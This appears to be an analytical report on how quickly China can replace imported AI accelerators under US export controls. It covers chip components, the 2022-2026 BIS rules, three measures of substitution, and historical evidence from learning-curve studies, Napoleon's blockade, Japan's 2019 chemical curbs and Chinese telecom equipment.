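# How fast can China replace imported AI chips? Forecasting substitution under export controls

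## AI accelerators, the export controls and three measures of substitution

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of those in use worldwide, and the Chinese telecom and electronics company Huawei designs China's leading line, Ascend. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced accelerators and some of the machines that make them. It later extended the controls to more machines, to the fast memory used in accelerators and, in November 2026, to renting advanced accelerators to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The Netherlands and Japan, where other leading makers of chip machinery are based, have added their own controls.

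China is responding with import substitution, which means replacing imported goods with domestic ones. The pace of substitution affects how much computing power Chinese AI developers will have and how long the controls can limit it. Forecasters who agree on the facts can still give very different estimates of that pace, because "replacing imported chips" can mean selling more domestic chips than foreign ones, making enough computing power at home, or making it without foreign parts. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of what an accelerator contains and what the controls forbid.

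### What an accelerator contains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, points out that people use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package, which holds several dies.

The logic die does the calculations. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units fit on it, how quickly they run and whether data reaches them in time. Chipmakers name the generations of their technology, or process nodes, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Nvidia and Huawei design their logic dies and leave the manufacturing to foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Foundries print circuits with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the newest printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and China cannot import them. Chinese foundries rely on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which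 must expose the same layer several times to print the finest features, slowing production and raising costs.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of fine wires. The speed of that connection matters most while a model is generating an answer, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. The kind of low-power memory used in phones can replace HBM, but it delivers data more slowly.

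Packaging joins an accelerator's logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A single logic die can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package set several dies side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. An assembly fault is more expensive when the package holds more components.

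Training a leading large model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, and each sits idle whenever data from the others arrives late, so the links between chips matter too. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks into one high-speed group, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack. Epoch AI considers linking chips arguably Huawei's most competitive area, since using more chips can make up for each being weaker. Software is a harder problem for Huawei. Programs use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN. Epoch AI judges CANN far less mature, so Huawei's users probably get a smaller share of their chips' specified speed than Nvidia's users do.

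These are the main firms and products at each stage:

| Stage | Outside China | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu |
| Linked systems | Nvidia's NVL72 | Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 |
| Software layer | CUDA | CANN |
| Chipmaking tools | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC, SMEE |

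Real products mix the two columns. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, had a Chinese design, but its most difficult parts were foreign. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### The export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and runs the American controls. Its rules usually require a licence rather than ban a sale outright. They also set out whether officials will review applications case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal. Most of the rules apply to Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

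Most accelerators are made in Asia, so a rule that covered only goods shipped from the United States would miss them. BIS therefore uses its foreign direct product rules to claim American jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools, which nearly every advanced foundry uses.

The first set of controls, issued in October 2022, covered high-performance chips, computers that contain them, and certain tools essential for making advanced chips. It also limited support by American citizens and companies for advanced chipmaking in China. BIS later explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it included the tools because domestic production would be another way for China to obtain the same chips. The controls were therefore meant to limit substitution as well as imports from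 the start.

A year later, in October 2023, BIS issued two more rules. One added more chipmaking tools to the controls. The other, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the performance limits for chips after Nvidia had designed versions for China that fell just inside the old ones. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might travel. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS described the package as closing loopholes and restricting China's ability to buy and make such chips. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement depended on the buyer's parent company as well as the destination, so chips sent to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country also needed a licence. BIS had to restate this in May 2026 in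 its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Until December 2024, a Chinese designer could still buy most of the world's HBM. A new US rule that month brought HBM under control, with compliance due from 31 December, by which time Huawei had a stockpile from Samsung. The rule also covered more tools and applied the foreign direct product approach to tools made outside the United States. A companion rule added companies to the Entity List, the register of foreign firms that need a licence for American goods, to hamper advanced chip production and the development of Chinese tools.

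Controls on finished chips leave a gap, because a designer in China can still order the silicon from a foreign foundry, directly or through another company, as the TSMC dies inside the Ascend 910C show. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. When a designer without approved or authorised status orders an advanced logic chip, they must now presume that it is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise by one of the routes in the rule.

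That same week BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The rule never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

The one large step towards looser controls came in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

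Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. The H200 has the same processing speed and faster memory, and it is within both limits. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's much newer B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 54,000, more than two and a half times the limit. Its memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second is also too high.

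Sales must meet several conditions. The seller must certify that American customers will face no delay and that the order will not take foundry capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. The change applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from third countries, and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere, stayed under the presumption of denial. Even if a sale is licensed, Chinese purchasing rules can discourage it.

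**November 2026.** All of these rules covered the movement of goods, so a Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could still rent one. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. A data centre in a third country could therefore serve Chinese customers using chips that they could not have bought. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) named Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, as one suspected seller of such access.

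BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes most of that route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s or 220 B300s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model. Networked data centres that work as a single unit are counted together. The requirement also applies to data centres that take on Chinese customers after their chips have arrived. Those that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days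 to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

How much of the earlier renting was lawful is now in dispute. Wiley reads the controls as not having barred it, while Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of past arrangements "significant but contestable".

The same rule requires a licence for advanced accelerators bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. The rule also formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens the foundry rule of January 2025. Foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption when an unapproved designer, or its parent company, is based in a country subject to the licence requirement.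 A report in South Korea's *Electronic Times* by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the tightening as aimed at Chinese firms that order advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. Until November, a fast track for approved packaging companies let such orders through.

BIS (2026) presented the remote-access rule as bringing rented computing into line with existing controls on physical shipments. The rule also affects substitution, because Chinese companies that lose access to rented Nvidia chips abroad have more reason to buy whatever they can get at home.

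### Three ways to measure substitution

Market share is the measure that appears most often in the news. It is the number of accelerators that domestic vendors sell in the country, divided by all accelerators sold there, in units or in revenue. Because imports stand in the denominator, the share can move a long way while domestic industry stands still. Some invented figures, in millions of chips a year, show how:

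| Case | Domestic | Imported | Total | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 25% |
| Imports collapse | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Both double | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 25% |

In the second case, domestic vendors go from a quarter of the market to more than four fifths without making any more chips, and the country gets 70% fewer new accelerators. In the third case, domestic production doubles but the domestic share stays the same. An export ban, a customs crackdown or an order to buy Chinese can therefore raise the domestic share sharply within a year, and large imports of licensed H200s could reverse the rise just as fast.

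Market share also depends on whether it is measured in units or revenue. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. If every imported chip in the example costs twice as much as a domestic one, the domestic share starts at 14% by revenue, compared with 25% by units, and rises to 71% after the collapse, compared with 83%. Neither measure counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggled ones are easy to miss. The forecasting question for market share is in what year domestic vendors will account for a given share, say 90%, of the accelerators sold in China, and it needs to specify whether that share is in units or revenue.

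Output is the total computing power of the accelerators that domestic firms produce in a year, excluding imports. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). To convert a chip, analysts divide its TPP by that of the H100. The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, or about half an H100e. A million of them would therefore count as roughly 500,000 H100e. If the domestic chips in the table are Ascend 950s and the imported ones are H200s, the collapse of imports cuts the country's new computing power from 3.5 million H100e to 0.7 million, while domestic output stays at 0.5 million.

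This measure is a much better guide to what China's industry can do, though it is based on chips' rated performance. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic die. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second between memory and logic, and the 950DT moves 4. Both count as half an H100e, although the 950DT is far better at the parts of AI work that depend on memory. The measure also leaves out software and the links between chips. Controls on tools, HBM and foreign foundries affect output directly, unlike controls on finished chips. The question here is how many H100e Chinese firms will produce in a given year, and when that will match what Chinese developers would otherwise have imported.

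Domestic output can be high and still depend on foreign parts. An Ascend 910C with TSMC dies and Korean memory counts as a domestic chip in a market survey and adds to domestic output, but Huawei could not have made it without access to those suppliers. Localisation depth measures how much of a domestic chip's supply chain (logic, memory, packaging and tools) is also domestic.

There is no single agreed measure of substitution, and averaging across the stages of production would mislead, because an accelerator needs all of its parts. Suppose that SMIC could make enough logic dies for a million accelerators a year, but Chinese memory makers could make enough HBM for only 300,000. Without imports or stockpiles, China could then make only 300,000 accelerators with HBM. Domestic parts can also depend on imports. A die from SMIC is a Chinese component, but SMIC may have made it with imported lithography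 machines, which need spare parts and servicing from abroad.

Greater depth can mean lower performance. Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, where the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because the 950 depends much more on SMIC, which can make small dies with less waste. The 950PR also appears not to use HBM, and it has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Such a chip is more localised than its predecessor but worse for some kinds of work. The foundry rules similarly lower the output Huawei can reach in the short run by cutting off dies from TSMC, and force it to use Chinese ones.

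Forecasting localisation depth means estimating when China could make a given volume of accelerators with no foreign suppliers of dies, memory, packaging or tools and no stockpiles left.

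## Economic theory and natural experiments on cut-off imports

An export control shields producers in the targeted country from foreign competition, much as a tariff would. Economists have debated for two centuries whether such protection helps a new industry develop, and they have studied a few cases in which war or politics suddenly cut off imports.

### Infant industries and the learning curve

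The infant-industry argument goes back at least to Alexander Hamilton in the United States and Friedrich List in Germany. A new producer has high costs because it lacks experience, and it cannot gain experience while buyers can get cheaper imports. Temporary protection gives it sales, and with enough sales its costs may fall until it can compete unaided.

Later economists attached two conditions to the case for protecting a new industry. John Stuart Mill held that the industry must eventually survive without protection. Charles Bastable added that its later gains must repay the cost of protecting it. Buyers bear that cost by paying more or using worse goods in the meantime, as Chinese AI developers do today. Mill's condition matters more for a forecast, because a government that wants chips for security reasons may keep paying for an industry that fails Bastable's test.

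Hamilton and List also assumed that the protected country decides how long protection lasts. Under export controls, US officials decide, and they can change their minds, as they did over the H200 in January 2026. A Chinese investor planning a factory has to guess how long Nvidia will stay out of the market, although the Chinese government can prolong the protection through purchasing rules.

Economists describe the effect of experience with a learning curve:

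unit cost = C1 × Q^(−b)

Here C1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units made so far, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If costs fall by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640, the eighth $512 and the 1,024th about $107. Solar panel costs have followed this kind of curve for decades.

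When two producers share the same C1 and b, the ratio of their costs depends only on the ratio of their cumulative outputs, raised to the power b. A follower with a tenth of the leader's experience has costs 2.1 times as high. Suppose that the follower's cumulative output doubles every year while the leader's triples, and set the follower's starting cost at 100:

| Year | Follower's cumulative output | Leader's cumulative output | Follower's unit cost | Leader's unit cost | Ratio of costs |
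|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 48 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 80 | 33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 90 | 64 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 51 | 16 | 3.1 |

The follower has almost halved its costs in three years but is further behind in relative terms than when it started. If the leader's cumulative output had grown by only 50% a year, the follower would have caught up after about eight years. A worldwide boom in accelerators therefore makes catching up harder for a producer that sells mainly at home.

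### How chipmakers learn

In chipmaking, experience mostly raises the yield, the fraction of dies that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of the early output of a new chip can be defective, and that experience can bring this below 10%. Raising the yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working die to a ninth, about the same reduction as ten doublings of cumulative output that each cut the cost by 20%. Little gain remains after that, so a follower can come close to the leader's yield on an old process despite having made far fewer chips. The leader stays ahead by moving to a new process.

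Irwin and Klenow studied DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM. They had quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Firms do not publish their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. Their model allowed firms to sell at a loss early on to gain experience. They then estimated how much each firm's costs fell as cumulative output grew at the firm itself, at other firms in its country and at foreign firms.

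Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, less than the 28% that the industry usually quoted from price data of the 1960s and 1970s. The estimates for individual chips are quite uncertain, because cumulative output and time increase together and their effects are hard to separate. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average fell only to 18%, but the estimate for the 1-megabit chip dropped to about 1% and the estimate for the 4-megabit chip rose to more than 31%.

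They also found that a firm learned roughly 30% as much from a chip made by another company, domestic or foreign, as from one of its own. All the other firms together had usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so a firm learned more in total from their production than from its own. In the example above, spillovers of this size would cut the follower's initial cost disadvantage from 2.1 times to about 1.4 times, and the disadvantage would barely grow over the three years.

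Chinese firms probably cannot learn from foreign ones at that rate today. Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether knowledge travelled through joint ventures, job changes or conversations between engineers, but their data come from a period when American and Japanese firms licensed technology to each other and invested in each other's countries. Grossman and Helpman, in a survey of theories of trade and technology, stress that trade's effect on technical progress depends on how far such knowledge spreads. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, reports that flows of technology between countries react far more than trade in goods to political distance, and that this effect has grown since 2017. American limits on US citizens' work for advanced Chinese chipmakers close off another channel for knowledge.

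Experience with one generation of memory chips helped substantially with the next in only two of the seven cases, the moves from 4 to 16 kilobits and from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit. Newcomers could therefore enter the market, and seven firms did so at the 64-kilobit generation, while five left. A Chinese company that missed earlier generations is not shut out of later ones, but what it learns from raising yields on one process node may help little on the next. Because product cycles lasted three to five years, Irwin and Klenow expected any gains from promoting the industry to be short-lived. Their result may be too pessimistic for logic dies, since a foundry makes many designs on the same process and can apply what it learns from one to another.

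### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Learning curves show how costs fall once a firm has customers. Researchers have a harder time establishing whether protection creates a lasting industry, because governments choose which industries to protect and nobody can observe the same industry without protection. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied a case in which the course of a war determined who received protection.

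From 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. His troops could close much of the North Sea coast, but Britain controlled the Mediterranean and, after Spain's revolt in 1808, could send goods into France over the Pyrenees. British cotton yarn became much more expensive to smuggle into northern France, while the south remained nearly as exposed to British yarn as before.

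Juhász measured protection as the increase in each department's effective distance from London, using shipping records to trace the smugglers' routes. In her 2015 draft, the average distance rises from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055. She compared the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 88 departments of the French Empire in 1803 and 1812. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of protection raised the predicted growth in spindles by about as much as an average department's capacity in 1812. She found no such effect in wool and leather, which were exposed to the same war but depended less on trade with Britain. The empire's total rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, while modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt.

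The regional advantage outlasted the war. Each additional spindle that a department had in 1812 because of protection led to two or three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Industrial output per person was also higher in these departments in 1860, but not by the end of the century.

A comparison between French regions cannot show that France caught up with Britain, and French spinners still had tariff protection after 1815. Trade figures are better evidence for Mill's condition. France went from being a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and by 1828 cotton made up 7.5% of its exports. The economic-history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, objects that French spinning still looked backward around 1860, judging by spindles per worker. Both findings are consistent, since protection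 seems to have produced a large and durable industry that stayed behind the leader. This is also a plausible outcome for Chinese accelerators.

Buyers paid much higher prices in the meantime. Records from one northern department show that a common grade of machine-spun yarn cost two to three times as much in 1807 to 1810 as it had in London before the blockade, partly because raw cotton had become expensive.

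Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843, so French spinners, like Chinese foundries, had restricted access to machinery. But in the 1780s French industrial spies acquired designs, the government paid at least 100 foreign machine builders, and one mill owner in Toulouse recruited 12 engineers from Britain. Hundreds of English-style machines were running in France well before the blockade. An early spinning jenny cost only about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and French mechanics could build such machines themselves. Neither is true of ASML's EUV machines for China, so the cotton evidence is a better guide to what Chinese foundries can do with the DUV machines they already own than to whether they can move beyond them.

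Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that her results are a poor argument for protection today, because multinational companies can now move technology and people between countries, helping them catch up faster. The chip controls obstruct such movement, so her caution applies less to China's chip industry than to most others. She also said that infant-industry arguments only really work for countries behind the technological frontier, as China is in advanced chips.

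### Where buyers turn when a supplier withdraws

A firm that loses a foreign supplier can look for another one abroad instead of waiting for a domestic industry to grow. South Korean chipmakers did this in 2019. That July, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to export three chemicals to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits; and fluorinated polyimide. Japan cited South Korea's handling of sensitive goods, while news media linked the measure to a dispute over wartime forced labour.

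Japan never banned the exports. The Taipei Times (2019) reported the first permit in early August, but Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reported that Japan did not approve exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride until November.

Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's monthly exports of these chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of related products, from January 2018 to May 2021. They made similar comparisons for South Korea's imports. The 2018 import shares and the estimated changes were:

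| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korea's imports, 2018 | Other main suppliers, 2018 | Change after July 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | China 63%, Taiwan 4% | Exports from Japan down 97%; imports from the US and Taiwan up |
| Photoresist | 88% | US 7%, China 3% | Little change from Japan; imports from Belgium up more than tenfold |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | US 26%, China 25% | No clear change |

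South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed, because other countries made up for the drop in Japanese supply. Subsidized Korean production may also have helped, but trade data cannot show how much.

The photoresist figures are harder to interpret because Japan restricted only certain types, mainly those for EUV lithography. These made up less than 1% of the customs category by quantity, so total imports from Japan barely changed. Most of the increase in imports from Belgium came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that South Korean firms were buying the expensive EUV type there. Samsung's new supplier was reportedly a joint venture between a Belgian research centre and JSR, a Japanese company, so the replacement was also imported and still partly Japanese. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* reports that Japan agreed in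 March 2023 to lift the restrictions.

Makioka and Zhang also found that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that firms put off buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to run them. Demand for memory chips was weak at the time, so the restrictions may explain only part of the fall.

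South Korea had alternative suppliers, including one in Belgium, and could still buy any machine it wanted. China has no alternative supplier of EUV machines, and the foreign direct product rules cover advanced accelerators from nearly every foundry that could make them.

For several years, however, Chinese firms turned to suppliers in other countries. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, tracked Chinese companies for three years before and after BIS added them to its restriction lists, and compared them with unlisted companies. The data on business relationships run to the third quarter of 2023. After listing, the companies cut ties with more American suppliers and formed more new ties with Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing non-American suppliers earned more revenue, especially those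 in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues cite ASML, whose lithography machines Chinese firms bought in greater numbers until the Dutch government restricted sales.

American suppliers also became wary of Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with such customers and formed 60% to 68% fewer new relationships with Chinese firms. The controls thus opened a wider market to Chinese suppliers than just the listed customers. They also cost the American suppliers about $130 billion in total stock-market value, and these suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the Chinese ones.

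This is the most direct econometric evidence on Chinese firms, and it shows them finding domestic suppliers within three years. But a count of suppliers is a poor measure of localisation depth, because a new Chinese source of cables counts as much as a new Chinese source of lithography machines. The data also do not measure whether the replacements were as good. Crosignani and colleagues also cite Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) as evidence that the controls stimulated Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology. New research can take years to affect what a factory produces, so an increase in research now would be compatible with either a fast or a slow rise in chip output.

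### Learning with restricted machinery

Controls on chipmaking tools can slow the learning itself. If a foundry cannot add machines, its annual output stays roughly flat, apart from gains in yield, and each doubling of its cumulative output takes twice as long as the last. A producer that makes the same number of chips every year completes its first three doublings at the end of years two, four and eight. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, it takes seven years from the end of year one to cut them by about half. The follower in the earlier table, whose cumulative output doubled annually, took three years.

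The repeated exposures that DUV machines need also raise the starting cost, C1. If they made the first chip 50% more expensive, the follower would need about three and a half times as much cumulative output as a competitor with newer machines to reach the same unit cost. The limit on its output makes that volume harder to reach. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on the history of export controls, cites reports that equipment shortages caused severe bottlenecks and low yields at Chinese chipmakers.

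Engineers can make up for some of the missing volume. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on yields and costs, whereas most earlier research treated it as a by-product of volume. A foundry with few machines and many engineers can therefore learn faster than its output would suggest. The article also found that some of this knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process, and that they lose part of it when they move the process elsewhere. Replacing imported tools with Chinese ones may cause a similar loss. If so, a foundry's yields could fall before they recover as it increases its localisation depth.

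## Telecom equipment: digital switches in the 1990s and Huawei after 2019

Telecom equipment is a natural comparison for AI chips, partly because Huawei makes both. Chinese companies have replaced foreign telecom equipment in two different situations. In the 1990s, they could buy foreign parts, and foreign manufacturers taught them a good deal. After 2019, Huawei had to replace parts that its suppliers could no longer legally sell to it.

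### How domestic switches took the market

A telephone switch connects one line to another. By the early 1980s the world's leading manufacturers were selling digital switches, which are in effect specialised computers, while Chinese factories made little more than telephones and some components. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008) traces how this changed. China imported its first digital switch, Fujitsu's F-150, at the end of 1982. Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian manufacturer, followed in 1984 and produced the S-1240 switch. Siemens formed a joint venture in Beijing in 1988, and the American company later called Lucent formed one in Qingdao in 1993. By 1995 every major model was reportedly in use in China, and local companies had only 4.4% of the Beijing-area market.

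The government offered foreign firms access to a huge market in return for technology. Its 1979 joint-venture law required foreign partners to bring advanced technology and equipment, and Shanghai Bell had to make large-scale integrated chips in China. Mu and Lee (2005), in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, count this bargain among the main causes of China's success, along with the spread of knowledge from Shanghai Bell to domestic firms and the government's promotion of the industry. Liu and Dalum are less sure that the bargain itself worked, because foreign partners often kept their key technology to themselves and the state-owned Chinese partners had little incentive to master it.

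Knowledge still spread from Shanghai Bell, which trained its customers' staff and opened maintenance centres around the country. It also needed local engineers to adapt the S-1240 switch to Chinese networks, and they did 80% of one main part of that work. Many engineers later left state-owned firms for Huawei and its rival ZTE. Chinese chipmakers have far fewer such opportunities to learn today because the US limits the work American citizens can do for them.

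A research institute under the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications developed a digital switch, the DS-2000, in 1986 but failed to commercialise it. The first success was the HJD-04. A state company that was a partner in Shanghai Bell commissioned it in 1989 from an engineering institute of the People's Liberation Army in Zhengzhou. The lead engineer had worked for years with the F-150. His team combined ideas from the F-150's centralised control system and the S-1240's distributed one with recent advances in computer design to produce a switch with up to 32 identical modules. They finished it in November 1991, and it went on sale in 1992 at half the price per line of existing products.

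The HJD-04 was a small, cheap switch for counties, towns and villages. Foreign manufacturers and their joint ventures concentrated on cities, where customers could afford their prices. ZTE launched a switch for rural areas in 1993, and Liu and Dalum date Huawei's C&C08 to 1995. According to Huawei's own account in Light Reading's *Huawei Claims Telephony Bragging Rights*, its first large-capacity model came in 1996 and a version for 100,000 subscribers in 1997. Huawei had started in villages, but that version went into service the same year in Beijing, where Siemens, Shanghai Bell and the Canadian company Nortel dominated.

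Demand was also growing quickly. China had 3 fixed telephones per 100 people in 1995 and 11 in 2000, so newcomers could sell switches to places that had never had one, without displacing foreign ones.

Liu and Dalum, citing Mu and Lee, put domestic firms' share of the digital switch market at about 10% in 1992 and 43% in 2000, still short of a majority eight years after the HJD-04 went on sale. If their share kept rising at the same average pace, about four percentage points a year, it passed 50% around 2002, ten years after the launch and twenty after the first import. Counting from the failed DS-2000 instead of the HJD-04 adds six years, so a forecaster who counts from the first successful product underestimates how long catching up took.

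These shares also depend on what counts as domestic. Shanghai Bell and the Siemens joint venture were among the three largest suppliers in 2000, and both manufactured in China. Switches made in China probably overtook imported ones well before Chinese-designed switches overtook foreign designs.

### What the state did

The state was involved at nearly every step. *Flying dragon heralds auspicious climate* (Wang and Sun, 1995) reports that the treasury set aside 500 million yuan to improve the HJD-04's quality and expand its production. The government then planned to combine the eight largest state manufacturers into a national champion, Great Dragon. Tech Monitor described the plan as an attempt to keep foreign companies from controlling the market for exchanges. The telecommunications ministry was the main buyer because it ran the telephone network, and it also controlled many of the factories,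 so it had its own reasons to want domestic suppliers.

Yet Great Dragon, which had 14% of the market in 1998, soon lost out to Huawei and ZTE, which Liu and Dalum describe as purely private. Datang, which grew out of a ministry research institute, also fell behind them. Liu and Dalum conclude that government support was important but probably not the main factor. This seems right for switches, where the domestic product was cheaper and suited a market that foreign firms had neglected.

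Mobile networks were harder for domestic manufacturers to enter. China adopted the European GSM standard in 1994, and patents on the technology and operators' existing investments kept them out for years. From 2001, the state-owned operator China Unicom bought equipment for a network using a rival American standard. Motorola won the largest share of the orders, ZTE won only a small one, and Huawei turned to markets abroad. State ownership of the buyer did not guarantee orders for Chinese suppliers when their equipment was less mature.

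The government later backed a Chinese standard for third-generation (3G) networks, TD-SCDMA. Chinese firms took 88% of the market in the third phase of China Mobile's TD-SCDMA purchases, which covered 200 cities, according to a consultancy's figures reported in Shanghai Daily. In September 2025 Tommi Uitto, the former head of Nokia's mobile networks business, put Western suppliers' share of the Chinese market at 3%. He expected China to exclude them altogether on national security grounds, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China's telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*. By then, however, Huawei had been a leading supplier worldwide for well over a decade, so purchasing policy completed a substitution that was already well advanced through competition.

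### Base stations after the sanctions

In 2019 the United States effectively barred American companies from supplying Huawei. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign companies, including TSMC, which had until September to finish its deliveries.

Huawei's 5G base stations, which connect phones to the network, depended on a processor called Tiangang that Huawei designed and TSMC made. According to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in October 2020, TSMC increased production in late 2019 and shipped Huawei more than two million of the chips before the deadline. Chinese operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning more than half of their orders. Assembly Magazine notes that both the antenna unit and the baseband unit, which processes the signals, contain Tiangang chips, so two million would equip at most a million stations. If Huawei supplied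 half of China's new stations at that pace, its stock could have lasted up to three years. Reports at the time gave a more cautious estimate, that it would last through 2021.

Huawei also redesigned its equipment to avoid American components, and it was shipping base stations without them by the end of 2019. Some of the substitutes were less sophisticated and may have raised power consumption. Huawei promised to compensate operators for part of the extra electricity cost.

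Kashio (2020), in *5G Base Station & Smartphone*, took apart a Huawei baseband unit. The main processors came from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, but the unit also contained reprogrammable chips from the American companies Xilinx and Lattice, networking chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and memory from Samsung. A smaller indoor unit combined HiSilicon processors with Japanese radio components. Kashio's reports mostly describe products at launch, so he may well have examined a version from before the redesign.

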